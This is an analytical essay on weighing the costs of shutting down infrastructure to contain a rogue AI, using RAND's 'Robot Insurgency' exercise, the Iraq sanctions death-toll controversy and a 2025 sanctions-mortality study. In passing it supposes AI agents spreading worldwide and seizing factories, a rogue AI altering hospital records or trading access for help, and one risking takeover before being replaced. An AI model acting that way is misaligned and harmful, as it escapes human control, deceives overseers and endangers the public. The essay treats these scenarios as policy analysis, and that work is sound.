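Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage, and that a Class 2 measure should require an extremely confident diagnosis and approval from the highest political level. But Gruetzemacher accepts that such confidence may be impossible to reach quickly, and suggests that a shutdown might have to begin by default if nobody can contact the people in charge of the infrastructure. A storm that brought down the phone lines could also meet that condition.

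#### The claim that billions would be affected

Gruetzemacher writes that Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies, but does not explain that figure. The claim is almost true by definition for a worldwide power shutdown, since most people use electricity. A blackout in one country could not directly affect billions, because no country has that many people. "Affect" can also mean anything from spoiled food to death. Gruetzemacher's summary goes further and refers to "life support equipment for billions", which cannot be literally true, because only a small share of people depend on such equipment.

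The chain of effects is realistic, though. In 2008 an ice storm caused widespread power failures in southern China. The failures disrupted water supplies, railways, medical services and supply chains, according to the *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024). Millions of people were stuck at railway stations, and food ran short and became more expensive in 11 provinces.

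Southern China could get help from places that still had power. In a worldwide shutdown there would be no such places, and the effects might be much worse than those of many separate blackouts added together. Researchers have measured deaths in individual blackouts, but using those figures to estimate deaths for Class 2 would take a lot of guesswork.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher proposes that officials set a threshold of damage to society for each incident, above which stronger containment would be justified. The threshold should roughly equal the damage that the containment measure itself might cause. If a regional blackout would probably kill 12,000 people, officials should not order one to contain an incident that threatens 500 lives.

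The rule is a sensible first check, but it is unclear whether it refers to damage the AI has already done or damage it might do. If it means past damage, officials would have to wait for thousands of deaths before trying to prevent more. If it means future damage, officials also need to know how likely that damage is and how much of it the measure would prevent, and the rule includes neither.

Some invented numbers show the difference this makes. Suppose an AI threatens 100,000 lives, and there is a 50% chance that officials have diagnosed the threat correctly. If they are right, a blackout would cut the risk of those deaths by 20 percentage points, say from 60% to 40%. The expected number of lives saved is:

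100,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10,000

The blackout would kill 12,000 people whether or not the diagnosis was right, so on average it would kill 2,000 more people than it saved. It would still pass Gruetzemacher's rule, because a threat to 100,000 people is far above a threshold of 12,000.

Officials can also use the calculation to compare a blackout with other choices. In the table below, all the numbers are again invented.

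| Choice | Chance the diagnosis is right | Cut in the risk | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to the measure | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout now | 50% | 20 points | 10,000 | 12,000 | −2,000 |
| Blackout after a day of checking supports the diagnosis | 70% | 15 points | 10,500 | 12,000 | −1,500 |
| Closing a few data centres now | 50% | 12 points | 6,000 | 1,000 | +5,000 |
| Blackout now, in a society that has prepared | 50% | 20 points | 10,000 | 6,000 | +4,000 |

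Closing a few data centres is the best choice here, even though it would reduce the risk less than a blackout would. Gruetzemacher's rule would not show officials this, because it tests one measure at a time.

Checking the diagnosis for a day helps only slightly in this example, because the AI gains time to spread. The same trade-off arises with the warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Isolated incidents count as level 2. At level 5, the mechanisms for controlling the AI have fundamentally failed and few options for containment remain. By the time officials were sure of the diagnosis, a shutdown might no longer achieve much.

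Such a measure could even increase the risk. Vermeer objects to the electromagnetic pulse partly because it might weaken people more than it weakened the AI. In that case, the measure would fail no matter how certain the diagnosis was or how many lives the AI threatened.

The calculation becomes unreliable when the threat is human extinction. Suppose the diagnosis has a 1% chance of being right and, if it is, the measure would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion lives at stake, the measure would save 800,000 lives on average. It would therefore pass even if it killed 500,000 people and the diagnosis was 99% likely to be wrong. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to justify those deaths. Gruetzemacher separately requires an extremely confident diagnosis before any Class 2 measure, which is a useful safeguard if officials don't drop it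 under pressure.

### What participants chose in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has tested how people might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that began in spring 2025. In total, about 50 people played members of a committee that advises the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

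The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water systems and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then the agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In every run, participants wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected and to isolate critical infrastructure from further attack. They preferred targeted shutdowns to a general one, but doubted that the government could carry out either. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely. They also asked for better estimates of the social and economic effects of the emergency measures they wanted, and for plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on US residents.

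Participants' suggestions for attacking the AI directly ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The pulse weapons came up in brainstorming, and Smith and colleagues do not report that any group settled on them. The exercise lasted only two hours, yet participants raised an option that Vermeer, who helped write up the exercise, considers probably unworkable.

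Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made the participants lean towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They also called isolating data centres that might be compromised a "no-regret" response, meaning that it would be right whoever was behind the attack. But a hospital could lose its records because of a mistaken suspicion. Smith and colleagues invited current officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, but do not list the health department, whose staff might have raised this problem.

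The exercise is weak evidence of what leaders would do in a real crisis. The participants risked nothing, and in the second half the organisers told them that AI agents were definitely responsible. Real leaders might have to decide with a 50% chance of being wrong about who was responsible.

### Preparing society for shutdowns

Participants in all four runs wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Gruetzemacher proposes something similar called "resilience to containment measures", which means preparing society so that a shutdown does less harm. Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher says no government has acted on that research. Medicines and power also need attention, as does natural gas in countries with cold winters.

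*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, makes more practical suggestions. Households could prepare to manage by themselves for a few days, as US authorities encouraged them to do in case of a terrorist attack. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls and alternative communications, even though these cost money to maintain. Data centres could develop ways to stop one customer's AI without disconnecting other customers, whose activity currently makes a misbehaving AI hard to identify.

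The simplest argument for these preparations is that they would reduce deaths in a shutdown. Many would be useful even if no government ever ordered a shutdown. A water utility that can run its pumps by hand is better prepared for storms and cyberattacks, and for the AI accidents that Jackson expects to become common.

Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders who believe a shutdown would cause catastrophic harm may hesitate to order one, even when it is the only way to stop an AI. Reducing the harm would make them more willing to act. It could also deter a hostile AI from trying to take control, because a threat to shut down its infrastructure would be more credible. The deterrence argument is more speculative. It works only on an AI that plans ahead and weighs its chances of success, and Gruetzemacher recognises that one that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway.

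### Whether readiness is also a danger

Leaders who are more willing to act will also act on weaker evidence, and up to a point they should. In the invented example, a blackout that kills 12,000 people is worth ordering only if the diagnosis has more than a 60% chance of being right. If preparation halves the deaths to 6,000, a chance of just over 30% is enough. But at 30%, seven out of ten such blackouts would be false alarms, and each would still kill 6,000 people.

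These false alarms would be justified if the estimates were accurate. The serious danger is that leaders overestimate how well society has prepared. Suppose they expect a blackout to kill 6,000 people, but the backup generators don't start and it kills 12,000. If they acted at just over 30% confidence, the shutdown would save about 6,000 lives on average, half as many as it took.

Preparation could also make leaders too confident that a rogue AI is responsible for a failure. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises AI companies for rehearsing "the day after" an AI catastrophe, which Axios had reported. Lawson sees the same pattern in thirty years of debate about cyberattacks, in which people treated disaster as inevitable and the media took the scenarios as evidence of the threat. An official who has rehearsed a rogue AI attack several times might be quicker to mistake an ordinary network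 failure for one. However, Lawson's criticism applies more to dramatic scenarios than to practical preparations such as spare water pumps, and a rehearsal could include false alarms as well as real attacks.

Rehearsing a network shutdown could also tempt a government to use one for other purposes, such as stopping a protest, mainly because shutdowns would be easier to order. Stockpiling food and keeping manual controls reduce the harm from a shutdown without making one easier to order, so a government could begin with those measures. It could also test them before any leader relied on the lower estimate of deaths, for example by having a city run its waterworks by hand for a day.

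## The embargo on Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Leaders considering a regional shutdown would want to know how many people it might kill. The embargo on Iraq shows how hard a death toll can be to establish, even years later. Politicians and researchers long repeated a figure of half a million dead children that is almost certainly false. The embargo still did serious harm, and it gave the Iraqi government new ways to make money and control its people.

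### What the embargo banned and exempted

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 661* (1990) required all states to stop buying Iraqi goods and to stop selling Iraq almost anything. It exempted medical supplies, but food only "in humanitarian circumstances". Under the Council's *Resolution 666* (1990), a committee would decide whether such circumstances existed. All fifteen Council members sat on the committee, which acted only by unanimous consent, so any member could block a request.

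Iraq imported about 70% of its food, and the government quickly introduced rations. The embargo stopped the oil exports that the country relied on to pay for imports. An Iraqi hospital could legally order medicine from abroad, but there was less and less money to pay for it.

In 1991 the Council twice offered to let Iraq sell some oil for food and medicine. Iraq refused, officially because the terms infringed its sovereignty. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the main report of the UN's Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, concludes that Iraqi leaders feared a relief programme would remove the pressure to lift the sanctions altogether. Foreign donors also held back aid because they wanted Iraq to pay for its own needs, according to MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999). In mid-1994 the Iraqi government cut the basic ration by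 a third.

### War damage and held-up spare parts

In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a six-week war. Its aircraft bombed Iraq's power stations and other infrastructure. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) describes how the bombing seriously affected electricity, clean water and sewage disposal. When the electricity fails, pumps stop bringing water to homes and carrying sewage away, and a hospital can lose its lights, refrigerators and clean water on the same day. Diarrhoeal disease became a major problem, and reports suggest that amoebic dysentery increased in 1994 and 1995 as conditions got worse.

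The embargo made it hard to repair the damage from the bombing. In late 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme gave Iraq a legal way to sell oil and pay for imports, but contracts under the programme still went to the sanctions committee. A contract went through unless a member objected within a set time. Members could also put a contract on hold, often because the goods had a "dual use", meaning they could have military as well as civilian uses.

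*Iraq: Security Council committee places more humanitarian contracts on hold* (UN News) reports that in one week of May, almost certainly in 2001, the committee released contracts worth $42 million and put others worth $238 million on hold. The new holds covered items such as water pumps and generators, and one electricity contract accounted for $147 million of the $238 million. Contracts on hold then totaled about $3.7 billion. In February of that year, the Government of Iraq (2001) had complained about 59 held contracts for water and sanitation, worth $168 million. The government had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but the amount is believable given the UN's total. Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group, attributes almost all the holds to the United States.

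The members' worry was reasonable, because a generator can power a barracks as easily as a waterworks. But a hold on one part could make other parts useless, since a new pump cannot run without electricity. Eight researchers who studied the programme for the Volcker inquiry found that medical supplies and equipment arrived sporadically and without coordination. They blamed both the holds and Iraq's lack of cooperation. The programme's design was another cause. It began as emergency relief and gave low priority even to repairs with no conceivable military use.

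A containment order could create the same problem with computer hardware. Officials might keep a water utility connected during a shutdown but refuse it replacement processors for fear that the rogue AI would obtain them. The exemption would then help the utility only until its old processors failed.

### How half a million deaths became an accepted figure

The International Study Team, a group of foreign researchers working independently of the Iraqi government, carried out the first large survey of child deaths in August and September 1991. Most of its interviewers were Jordanian students. The team estimated that 46,900 more children under five died in the first eight months of 1991 than would have died at the earlier rate. Those months included the war, two uprisings and the flight of many families, so the estimate is weak evidence of the effect of the embargo alone.

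The claim that sanctions killed half a million Iraqi children came from a 1995 survey of families in Baghdad. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ran the survey, using interviewers from the Iraqi government, and found an almost fivefold rise in child mortality. Two researchers, Sarah Zaidi and Mary Fawzi, applied the Baghdad result to the whole country, blamed sanctions for the entire rise, and estimated that 567,000 children had died. In 1996 the television journalist Lesley Stahl cited the half-million figure to Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, and asked whether the price was worth it. Albright answered that "we think the price is worth it", and later regretted not having challenged the figure.

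The estimate was already proving unreliable, as Spagat (2010) recounts in *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions*. Zaidi returned to Baghdad in 1996 and re-interviewed some of the families, this time with an international supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer in each team. The teams confirmed nine of the deaths from the first survey and could not confirm 65. The results of a third round in 1997 were less clear, because nine of 26 women again reported deaths that they had disavowed the year before. Zaidi partly retracted the estimate, though few people noticed, and later told Spagat that "some" Iraqi interviewers had probably recorded deaths that never happened.

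In 1999 a much bigger survey by UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, seemed to confirm the original figure. UNICEF interviewed mothers in about 38,000 households, surveying the Kurdish north separately because it had been outside Saddam Hussein's control since the early 1990s. In the centre and south, the Iraqi government again supplied the interviewers. The survey looked very good on paper. The interviewers had medical training and took full birth histories, and a panel of outside experts found no problems. The survey found that under-five mortality in the centre and south had more than doubled.

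UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Against a constant late-1980s mortality rate, the same data give about 400,000 excess deaths. Both totals include deaths from the war and its aftermath, which many people who repeated the 500,000 figure didn't mention.

| Survey | Area | Who supplied the interviewers | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births |
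|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, International Study Team | All Iraq | The team itself | 43 in the five years before 1991; 128 in January to August 1991 |
| 1995, Food and Agriculture Organization | Baghdad | The Iraqi government | 41 before the embargo; 198 during it |
| 1996, repeat visits | Baghdad | The Iraqi government, with a Jordanian interviewer in each team | 38 |
| 1999, UNICEF | Centre and south | The Iraqi government | 56 in 1984–89; 131 in 1994–99 |
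| 1999, UNICEF | Kurdish north | The Kurdish authorities | 128 in 1991; 68 in 1993 |
| 2004, 2006 and 2011, UN-backed surveys | All Iraq | Mainly Iraqi and Kurdish authorities, after Saddam Hussein's fall | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

### The evidence against the figure

Some of the 1999 results looked odd from the start. The embargo also applied to the Kurdish north, yet child mortality there fell sharply after 1991. The north had good farmland and porous borders, but it had also been poorer before the war, and perhaps a fifth of its people were displaced. In the centre and south, mortality supposedly kept rising until 1998, even after food from the relief programme had begun to arrive.

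After the invasion of 2003, researchers could survey the whole country without Saddam Hussein's officials. Mothers' reports in the three surveys in the last row of the table show only a slight rise in child deaths between 1990 and 1991, and no huge, lasting one. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the doubling never happened and that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted.

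Another survey, published in 2008, gives the most convincing evidence of tampering. For the Kurdish north, where Saddam Hussein had no power, it estimated 78 deaths per 1,000 births in the mid-to-late 1990s, fairly close to UNICEF's 68. For the centre and south, where his government supplied the interviewers, it estimated 56, while UNICEF's figure was 130.

The later surveys have weaknesses too. In 2004 the organisers thought mothers were leaving out so many deaths that they sent interviewers back to every household, and the reported mortality was still surprisingly low. The Volcker inquiry's researchers largely dismissed that survey. They thought child mortality had been about 85 per 1,000 even before the 1991 war, far above the levels in most of the surveys. By 2011 some mothers were recalling deaths from twenty years earlier, and Dyson and Cetorelli accept that older women report fewer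 of them. The level of child mortality in the 1990s is therefore still uncertain. But forgetfulness could hide a doubling of child mortality only if mothers had forgotten far more deaths from the embargo years than from the 1980s, and there is no obvious reason for them to have done so.

Some campaigners still reject this conclusion. GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* says that Iraqis held funeral processions for their children almost daily. The processions took place, but after Saddam Hussein's fall an Iraqi doctor told a journalist that hospital staff had orders to keep dead children in the morgue until there were enough bodies for a mass funeral protesting sanctions. If that account is right, the deaths were real, but the funerals are poor evidence of how many children had died or why.

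Dyson and Cetorelli say the deception is "beyond doubt", and the numbers were almost certainly wrong. They do not know, however, whether officials changed the data afterwards or put pressure on the interviewers. Fear may have been enough in some cases, because an interviewer who worked for Saddam Hussein's government and reported few deaths might well have expected trouble.

The statistics looked more reliable than they were. One group of researchers calculated from the 1999 data, with 95% certainty, that the war and sanctions had killed between 380,000 and 480,000 children. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports this range alongside much lower estimates. The range accounts for the chance that the sampled families were unusual, but not for the chance that they gave false answers.

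The false figure was later used to defend the invasion of Iraq as well. In 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, told an official inquiry that child mortality had been 130 per 1,000 under Saddam Hussein and was now 40. The UN had revised its own estimates in 2009, with little publicity.

People would have similar reasons to misreport the harm from an AI shutdown. A company whose model the government had switched off would want its customers' losses to look large, while the officials who ordered the shutdown would want them to look small. A rogue AI with access to hospital records could alter the evidence directly. The repeat visits to Baghdad suggest a fairly easy precaution, which is to have outsiders check a sample of the reported deaths before anyone relies on the total.

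### The harm that remains well supported

Even without the half-million figure, there is good evidence that Iraqis went hungry. By 1994–95 the average food supply had fallen below 2,000 kilocalories per person a day, according to researchers for the Independent Inquiry Committee. In the centre and south, the share of children under five who were stunted (too short for their age, a sign of poor diet and repeated illness) rose from about 18% in 1991 to more than 30% in 1996. After food shipments began in 1997, the food supply rose to between 2,500 and 3,000 kilocalories, and by 1999 the share of stunted children had fallen to about 22%.

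Iraqi officials were involved in producing much of the data from these years, so these figures also warrant some caution. But the government was campaigning against sanctions, so it had little reason to invent an improvement in children's health while they were in force.

The researchers estimated that the war and the embargo together caused up to 68,000 additional deaths among children under five between 1991 and 1995. If the later surveys are right, the true number may be much lower. The researchers found no reliable estimate for the years of the programme, so nobody knows how many children it saved. They did not try to estimate deaths among older children and adults.

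Hunger increased greatly, but child mortality rose only slightly. The rations probably helped prevent deaths, and so did vaccination, which health workers kept up throughout the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government also became better at evading the sanctions. These protections resemble the "resilience to containment measures" that Gruetzemacher recommends, but a city that lost its power grid overnight would not have the months or years that Iraq had to adapt.

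Dyson and Cetorelli go further and describe the sanctions as a "very small part" of the troubles that Saddam Hussein brought on Iraq. That is hard to reconcile with the hunger of the mid-1990s, but they are right that the country was already in trouble. Income per person fell by 57% during the war with Iran in the 1980s, according to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*. The two wars, the uprisings and the embargo came so close together that no survey of Iraq alone can isolate the embargo's effect, which is one reason other researchers have compared death rates across many countries.

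### How the government profited from Oil-for-Food

In 1995 the Security Council made Iraq a third offer, and the following year Iraq accepted. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq sold oil and the buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled. At first, 53% of the money went to food, medicine and other civilian goods for the centre and south, and 13% went to such goods for the Kurdish north. Most of the rest compensated victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme before the US-led invasion of 2003 ended the embargo.

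The basic flaw of the Oil-for-Food Programme was that Iraq could choose who bought its oil and, except in the north, who supplied its goods. Companies that wanted the business had a reason to do favours for the government, and from 2000 the government demanded them on a large scale.

A kickback worked roughly like this. Suppose a company was willing to deliver wheat for $1 million. An Iraqi ministry would have it write a contract for $1.1 million, which the UN account paid in full. The company kept the $1 million it had wanted and passed $100,000 to the government under a label such as "after-sales service". That left the account with $100,000 less to spend on food. Companies also paid kickbacks through inflated fees for transport inside Iraq.

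The government also made oil buyers pay a surcharge of 10 to 50 cents a barrel, which they paid into Iraqi accounts abroad or delivered in cash to Iraqi embassies. Iraq tried to set a low official price so that buyers would have enough profit to pay the surcharge. In December 2000 the UN refused the price, and Iraq's oil trade stopped for twelve days. Many buyers stayed away for longer, and over three months the programme lost more than $2 billion in expected revenue, nearly nine times what the government ever collected in surcharges.

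Iraq earned far more from smuggling than from either scheme. It sold oil outside the programme to Jordan, Syria, Turkey and others, and the inspectors had no authority to check those sales.

| Source of illicit income | Before the programme | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sold outside the programme | $2.6 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Kickbacks on imported goods | – | $1.58 billion |
| Surcharges on oil | – | $0.23 billion |
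| Total | $2.6 billion | $10.2 billion |

These amounts are from the inquiry's September 2005 report. The Independent Inquiry Committee's final report a month later, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), lowers the kickback total by about $40 million and links the kickbacks to contracts of 2,253 companies, well over half of all suppliers. Some of those companies may not have known about the kickbacks, because an agent could have paid on their behalf.

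The sanctions committee could have done more about this. In 2001 and 2002 UN staff sent it at least seventy reports of contracts with suspicious prices, and its members seem to have put only one of those contracts on hold because of the price. Over the same period they were holding up pumps and generators worth far more than the kickbacks. Politics also protected the smugglers. The United States tolerated Iraq's trade with Jordan and Turkey, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. Syria joined the Council in 2002, and the committee's unanimity rule then let it block any inquiry into its own purchases. The rule did help once. From October 2001 Britain and the United States withheld approval of the oil price until after loading, which reduced the buyers' profits, and Iraq dropped the surcharge within a year.

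### Who controls the rations

Besides gaining money, the government distributed the food in the centre and south. The inquiry's researchers judged that putting rations in the hands of such a government predictably increased its control over the population. When asked how parents could have agreed to the mass funerals, the doctor who had described them replied that Iraq was not a country "in which one disagreed", and that in any case the family received 50 kilos of rice and 50 kilos of flour.

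The government used oil in much the same way abroad. It gave politicians, journalists and others who might help to end the sanctions rights to buy oil, which they could sell for a commission. One recipient was Benon Sevan, the UN official in charge of the programme.

This is elite capture in both its forms, since Saddam Hussein's circle escaped the hardship of the embargo and profited from the exemption meant to relieve it. *Unsanctioned Suffering*, a 1996 report by the human rights group CESR, repeated the false mortality figures, but it correctly observed that six years of sanctions had not loosened the government's control. Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the invasion.

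The embargo deprived Saddam Hussein's government of free use of most of its oil revenue, and the inquiry credits the sanctions with helping to keep weapons of mass destruction out of its hands. But the government became more powerful relative to ordinary Iraqis, who had less of their own and needed more from the state. A restriction can therefore increase a ruler's power over the population even as it weakens the ruler abroad.

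In the Kurdish north, by contrast, UN agencies ran the relief effort. They wasted money on projects they didn't know how to manage, and local authorities sometimes interfered. But the inquiry considered their food distribution a success, and child malnutrition fell faster after the programme began.

After a network shutdown or a power cut, somebody would similarly have to decide who got the remaining connections and electricity. A government could favour loyal regions, or a cloud company its largest customers. If the rogue AI still controlled a payment system or part of the grid, it might be able to trade access for help. Officials could make favouritism harder by deciding before a crisis which services to reconnect first, publishing the list, and leaving exceptions to people who have nothing to gain from them.

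## Sanctions and death rates: the 152-country study of 2025

Comparing many countries over many years can partly separate the effect of sanctions from that of war and other crises, which was impossible with data from Iraq alone. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compares death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It estimates that unilateral sanctions, meaning those that the United States or the European Union imposes without the UN, cause 564,258 deaths a year, which is about as many as all wars cause by some estimates. Sanctions plausibly raise death rates, but the total is far too uncertain to state so exactly.

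### How the study separates sanctions from other causes

Countries under sanctions are usually in trouble already, so a simple comparison can exaggerate the harm sanctions do. *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2019) studied 98 poorer countries and found that men's life expectancy was 14.7 years lower in years with UN sanctions than in years without any. After comparing sanctioned countries with similar ones, it attributed only 1.2 to 1.4 years of lost life expectancy to the sanctions, about a tenth of the original difference.

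Rodríguez and colleagues start from an equation for the death rate of each age group in each country and year:

log of death rate = γ × sanctions + β × other conditions + country effect + year effect + error

"Sanctions" is 1 if the country is under sanctions that year and 0 if it isn't, so γ is the effect being estimated. The other conditions include income, war, democracy and girls' schooling. The country effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a country, such as its climate. The year effect accounts for changes that reach every country, such as a new vaccine. Economists call these two terms fixed effects. With fixed effects included, γ depends on how far a country's death rate departs from its own usual level, and from the world trend, while it is under sanctions.

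The researchers also reweight the comparison group, giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resemble the sanctioned ones, so that the two groups match on average. A poor dictatorship might count for much more than Norway, which might count for almost nothing. Reweighting can only balance measured conditions.

To check when death rates began to rise, the 2025 paper uses an event study, which estimates the effect separately for the three years before sanctions, the first three years under them, years four to six, and later years. If death rates were already rising before the sanctions, something else must have started the rise.

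The last method, instrumental variables, requires a factor that makes sanctions more likely but has no other connection with death rates. The researchers chose votes in the UN General Assembly, because Western governments rarely impose unilateral sanctions on countries that vote as they do. If voting differently from the West affects health only by making sanctions more likely, any extra deaths in countries that vote differently must come from the sanctions.

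### How many more people die

Across all types of sanctions, mortality among children under five was 8.4 log points higher than expected without sanctions, or about 8.8% (e^0.084 ≈ 1.088). If 40 of every 1,000 children would have died without sanctions, about 43.5 die with them. The 95% interval is 3.9 to 13.0 log points, or about 41.6 to 45.6 deaths per 1,000 in this example.

The rise is relative to what would have happened without sanctions, so child mortality can fall even while sanctions are killing children. For example, a country's rate might fall from 50 deaths per 1,000 to 43.5 over a decade under sanctions, when it would have fallen to 40 without them. Someone looking only at that country's statistics would not notice the harm.

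The table gives the main estimates. The types overlap, so the deaths in the last column cannot be added together.

| Type of sanctions | Under five: log points (95% interval) | Ages 60 to 80: log points (95% interval) | Estimated deaths a year, 2012–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.4 (3.9 to 13.0) | 2.4 (0.9 to 4.0) | 777,000 |
| Economic | 7.5 (2.6 to 12.4) | 2.5 (0.7 to 4.3) | 629,000 |
| Non-economic, such as arms and travel bans | 8.4 (3.5 to 13.3) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.5) | – |
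| Unilateral | 6.9 (3.0 to 10.8) | 2.1 (0.7 to 3.5) | 564,000 |
| UN | 0.2 (−10.8 to 11.2) | 0.2 (−2.2 to 2.6) | – |

The two most quoted numbers, 8.4 log points and 564,258 deaths, come from different rows of the study's results. For unilateral sanctions, under-five mortality rises by 6.9 log points, or about 7%.

To convert the percentages into deaths, the researchers estimated how many people would have died in each sanctioned country without the sanctions and subtracted that from the recorded deaths. They estimated that unilateral sanctions caused 3.6% of all deaths in the countries under them, with a 95% interval of 367,838 to 760,677 deaths a year. The calculation applies the same percentages to every country under unilateral sanctions, whether it faces an embargo or much milder measures. A populous country under mild sanctions can therefore add more deaths to the total than a small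 country under harsh ones, even if the mild sanctions did little harm.

Children under five account for 51% of the deaths that the researchers attribute to sanctions since 1970. The estimated percentage rise in death rates is smallest among people aged 60 to 80, but many more of them die in any year, so a small rise still means many deaths. For example, if 300 of every 10,000 people in that age group die each year, a rise of 2.4% means about seven more deaths. If 10 of every 10,000 children aged five to ten die each year, the estimated rise of 7.9% means less than one more death.

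The effect also seems to grow the longer sanctions last. Infant mortality was 5.9 log points higher in the first three years of economic sanctions, 8.3 in years four to six, and 10.0 after that. The intervals around these estimates overlap a great deal (the first runs from 1.6 to 10.2 and the last from 3.2 to 16.9), so the growth is less certain than the effect. Some of the growth may also come from a change in which countries are compared, because short episodes drop out of the later periods and the countries that remain may be worse off.

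### The missing effect of UN sanctions

Rodríguez and colleagues detected no effect of UN sanctions on death rates at any age. They suggest this is because UN decisions get more public scrutiny and the Security Council has usually tried to spare civilians in recent decades, whereas the United States often uses sanctions to try to change a government by putting pressure on the whole country. The dollar's role in world banking also gives the United States a reach that the UN lacks.

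The difference between UN and unilateral sanctions may not exist. The interval for UN sanctions in the table is so wide that it contains the estimate for unilateral sanctions. When the researchers put both kinds into one equation, the UN estimate for children under five rose from 0.2 to 8.0 log points, close to the 8.5 for unilateral sanctions, but it was still too imprecise to count as a detected effect. One likely reason for the rise is that, when UN sanctions are tested alone, the comparison group includes countries under US or EU sanctions. The researchers warn that they cannot rule out substantial harm from UN sanctions.

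Gutmann and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In their data from 1977 to 2012, an average episode of UN sanctions reduced life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, and an episode of US sanctions by only 0.4 to 0.5. They argue that US sanctions do less harm because a country can replace one trading partner more easily than all of them. *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025), a letter that otherwise supports the 2025 study, points out this conflict and calls for a direct comparison of the two sets of results.

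Neither result for the UN is very reliable. Gutmann and colleagues had only 64 country-years of UN sanctions among 2,483 observations. Most of those sanctions were mild, and a larger share were mild than among American sanctions, so it is rather surprising that the estimated effect was about three times as large. The Security Council tends to act on countries in severe crisis, so the estimate may include some harm from the crisis itself, despite the reweighting. Governments planning a joint shutdown to contain a rogue AI therefore have no good evidence that UN approval would make it safer or more dangerous for the public.

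### Doubts about the estimate

#### Reverse causation and sudden crises

The event study found no clear rise in death rates in the three years before sanctions began, which counts against the idea that countries attract sanctions because conditions there are getting worse. Gutmann and colleagues also looked at countries that were only threatened with sanctions, which should have been in similar trouble, and found no comparable loss of life expectancy.

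A sudden crisis is harder to rule out as the cause of higher death rates. If soldiers overthrow a government in March and the United States imposes sanctions in April, annual data can't separate the effects of the coup from those of the sanctions. The controls for war and democracy help, but they can miss other effects of a coup, such as an emptied treasury or doctors leaving the country.

The results for non-economic sanctions make this worry more serious. An arms embargo or a travel ban on generals should do little harm to young children, yet the estimated rise in under-five mortality is at least as large as for economic sanctions. Part of the reason is that many countries are under both kinds at once. When Rodríguez and colleagues put both into one equation, the estimated increases were 5.2 log points for economic sanctions and 4.5 for non-economic ones, though the true effect of the second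 could be zero. Banks and shippers may avoid a country under any kind of sanctions, and this overcompliance could do harm. But both estimates may instead include deaths from the crises that led to the sanctions.

However, the study holds income constant, although sanctions can make a country poorer. An earlier paper by two of the *Sanctioned to Death?* researchers estimated that UN sanctions reduce a target's GDP by 25% and US sanctions by 13%. If sanctions kill partly through poverty, the study's estimate will miss some of the deaths.

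#### The voting instrument

Rodríguez and colleagues see "no obvious channel" other than sanctions by which a country's foreign policy could affect its people's health, but aid seems a fairly obvious one. Western donors may give less to governments that oppose them, and poor countries use aid to pay for clinics. The researchers respond to a related objection, that such governments may also run their economies badly, by adding controls for trade and economic policy. The effect of sanctions remains in most of those tests, but this does not rule out aid as another channel.

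The instrument also gives strangely large results. The estimated rise in under-five mortality is 26 log points for sanctions of any type, which would turn 40 deaths per 1,000 into about 52. For economic sanctions, the estimated rise in newborn mortality is 62 log points, or 87%. Sanctions that arise from foreign policy disputes could be unusually harmful, but more likely the votes reflect something else that affects mortality. For unilateral sanctions, the instrument shows a clear effect only on newborns and infants. The death toll is based on the smaller estimates from the reweighted comparison, so it doesn't depend on the instrument, but the instrument adds little support to it.

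#### Death rates that are partly estimates

Many poor countries do not register every death, so the UN fills the gaps with surveys and statistical models. *Estimating age-sex-specific adult mortality in the World Population Prospects* (Chao, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model for adults. Such models usually smooth the figures over time, which could hide a sudden rise in deaths or spread it over the years before and after. Where records of adult deaths are scarce, the estimates for adults may also rely partly on child mortality or on patterns from other countries, so finding an effect in several age groups would be weaker confirmation than it looks.

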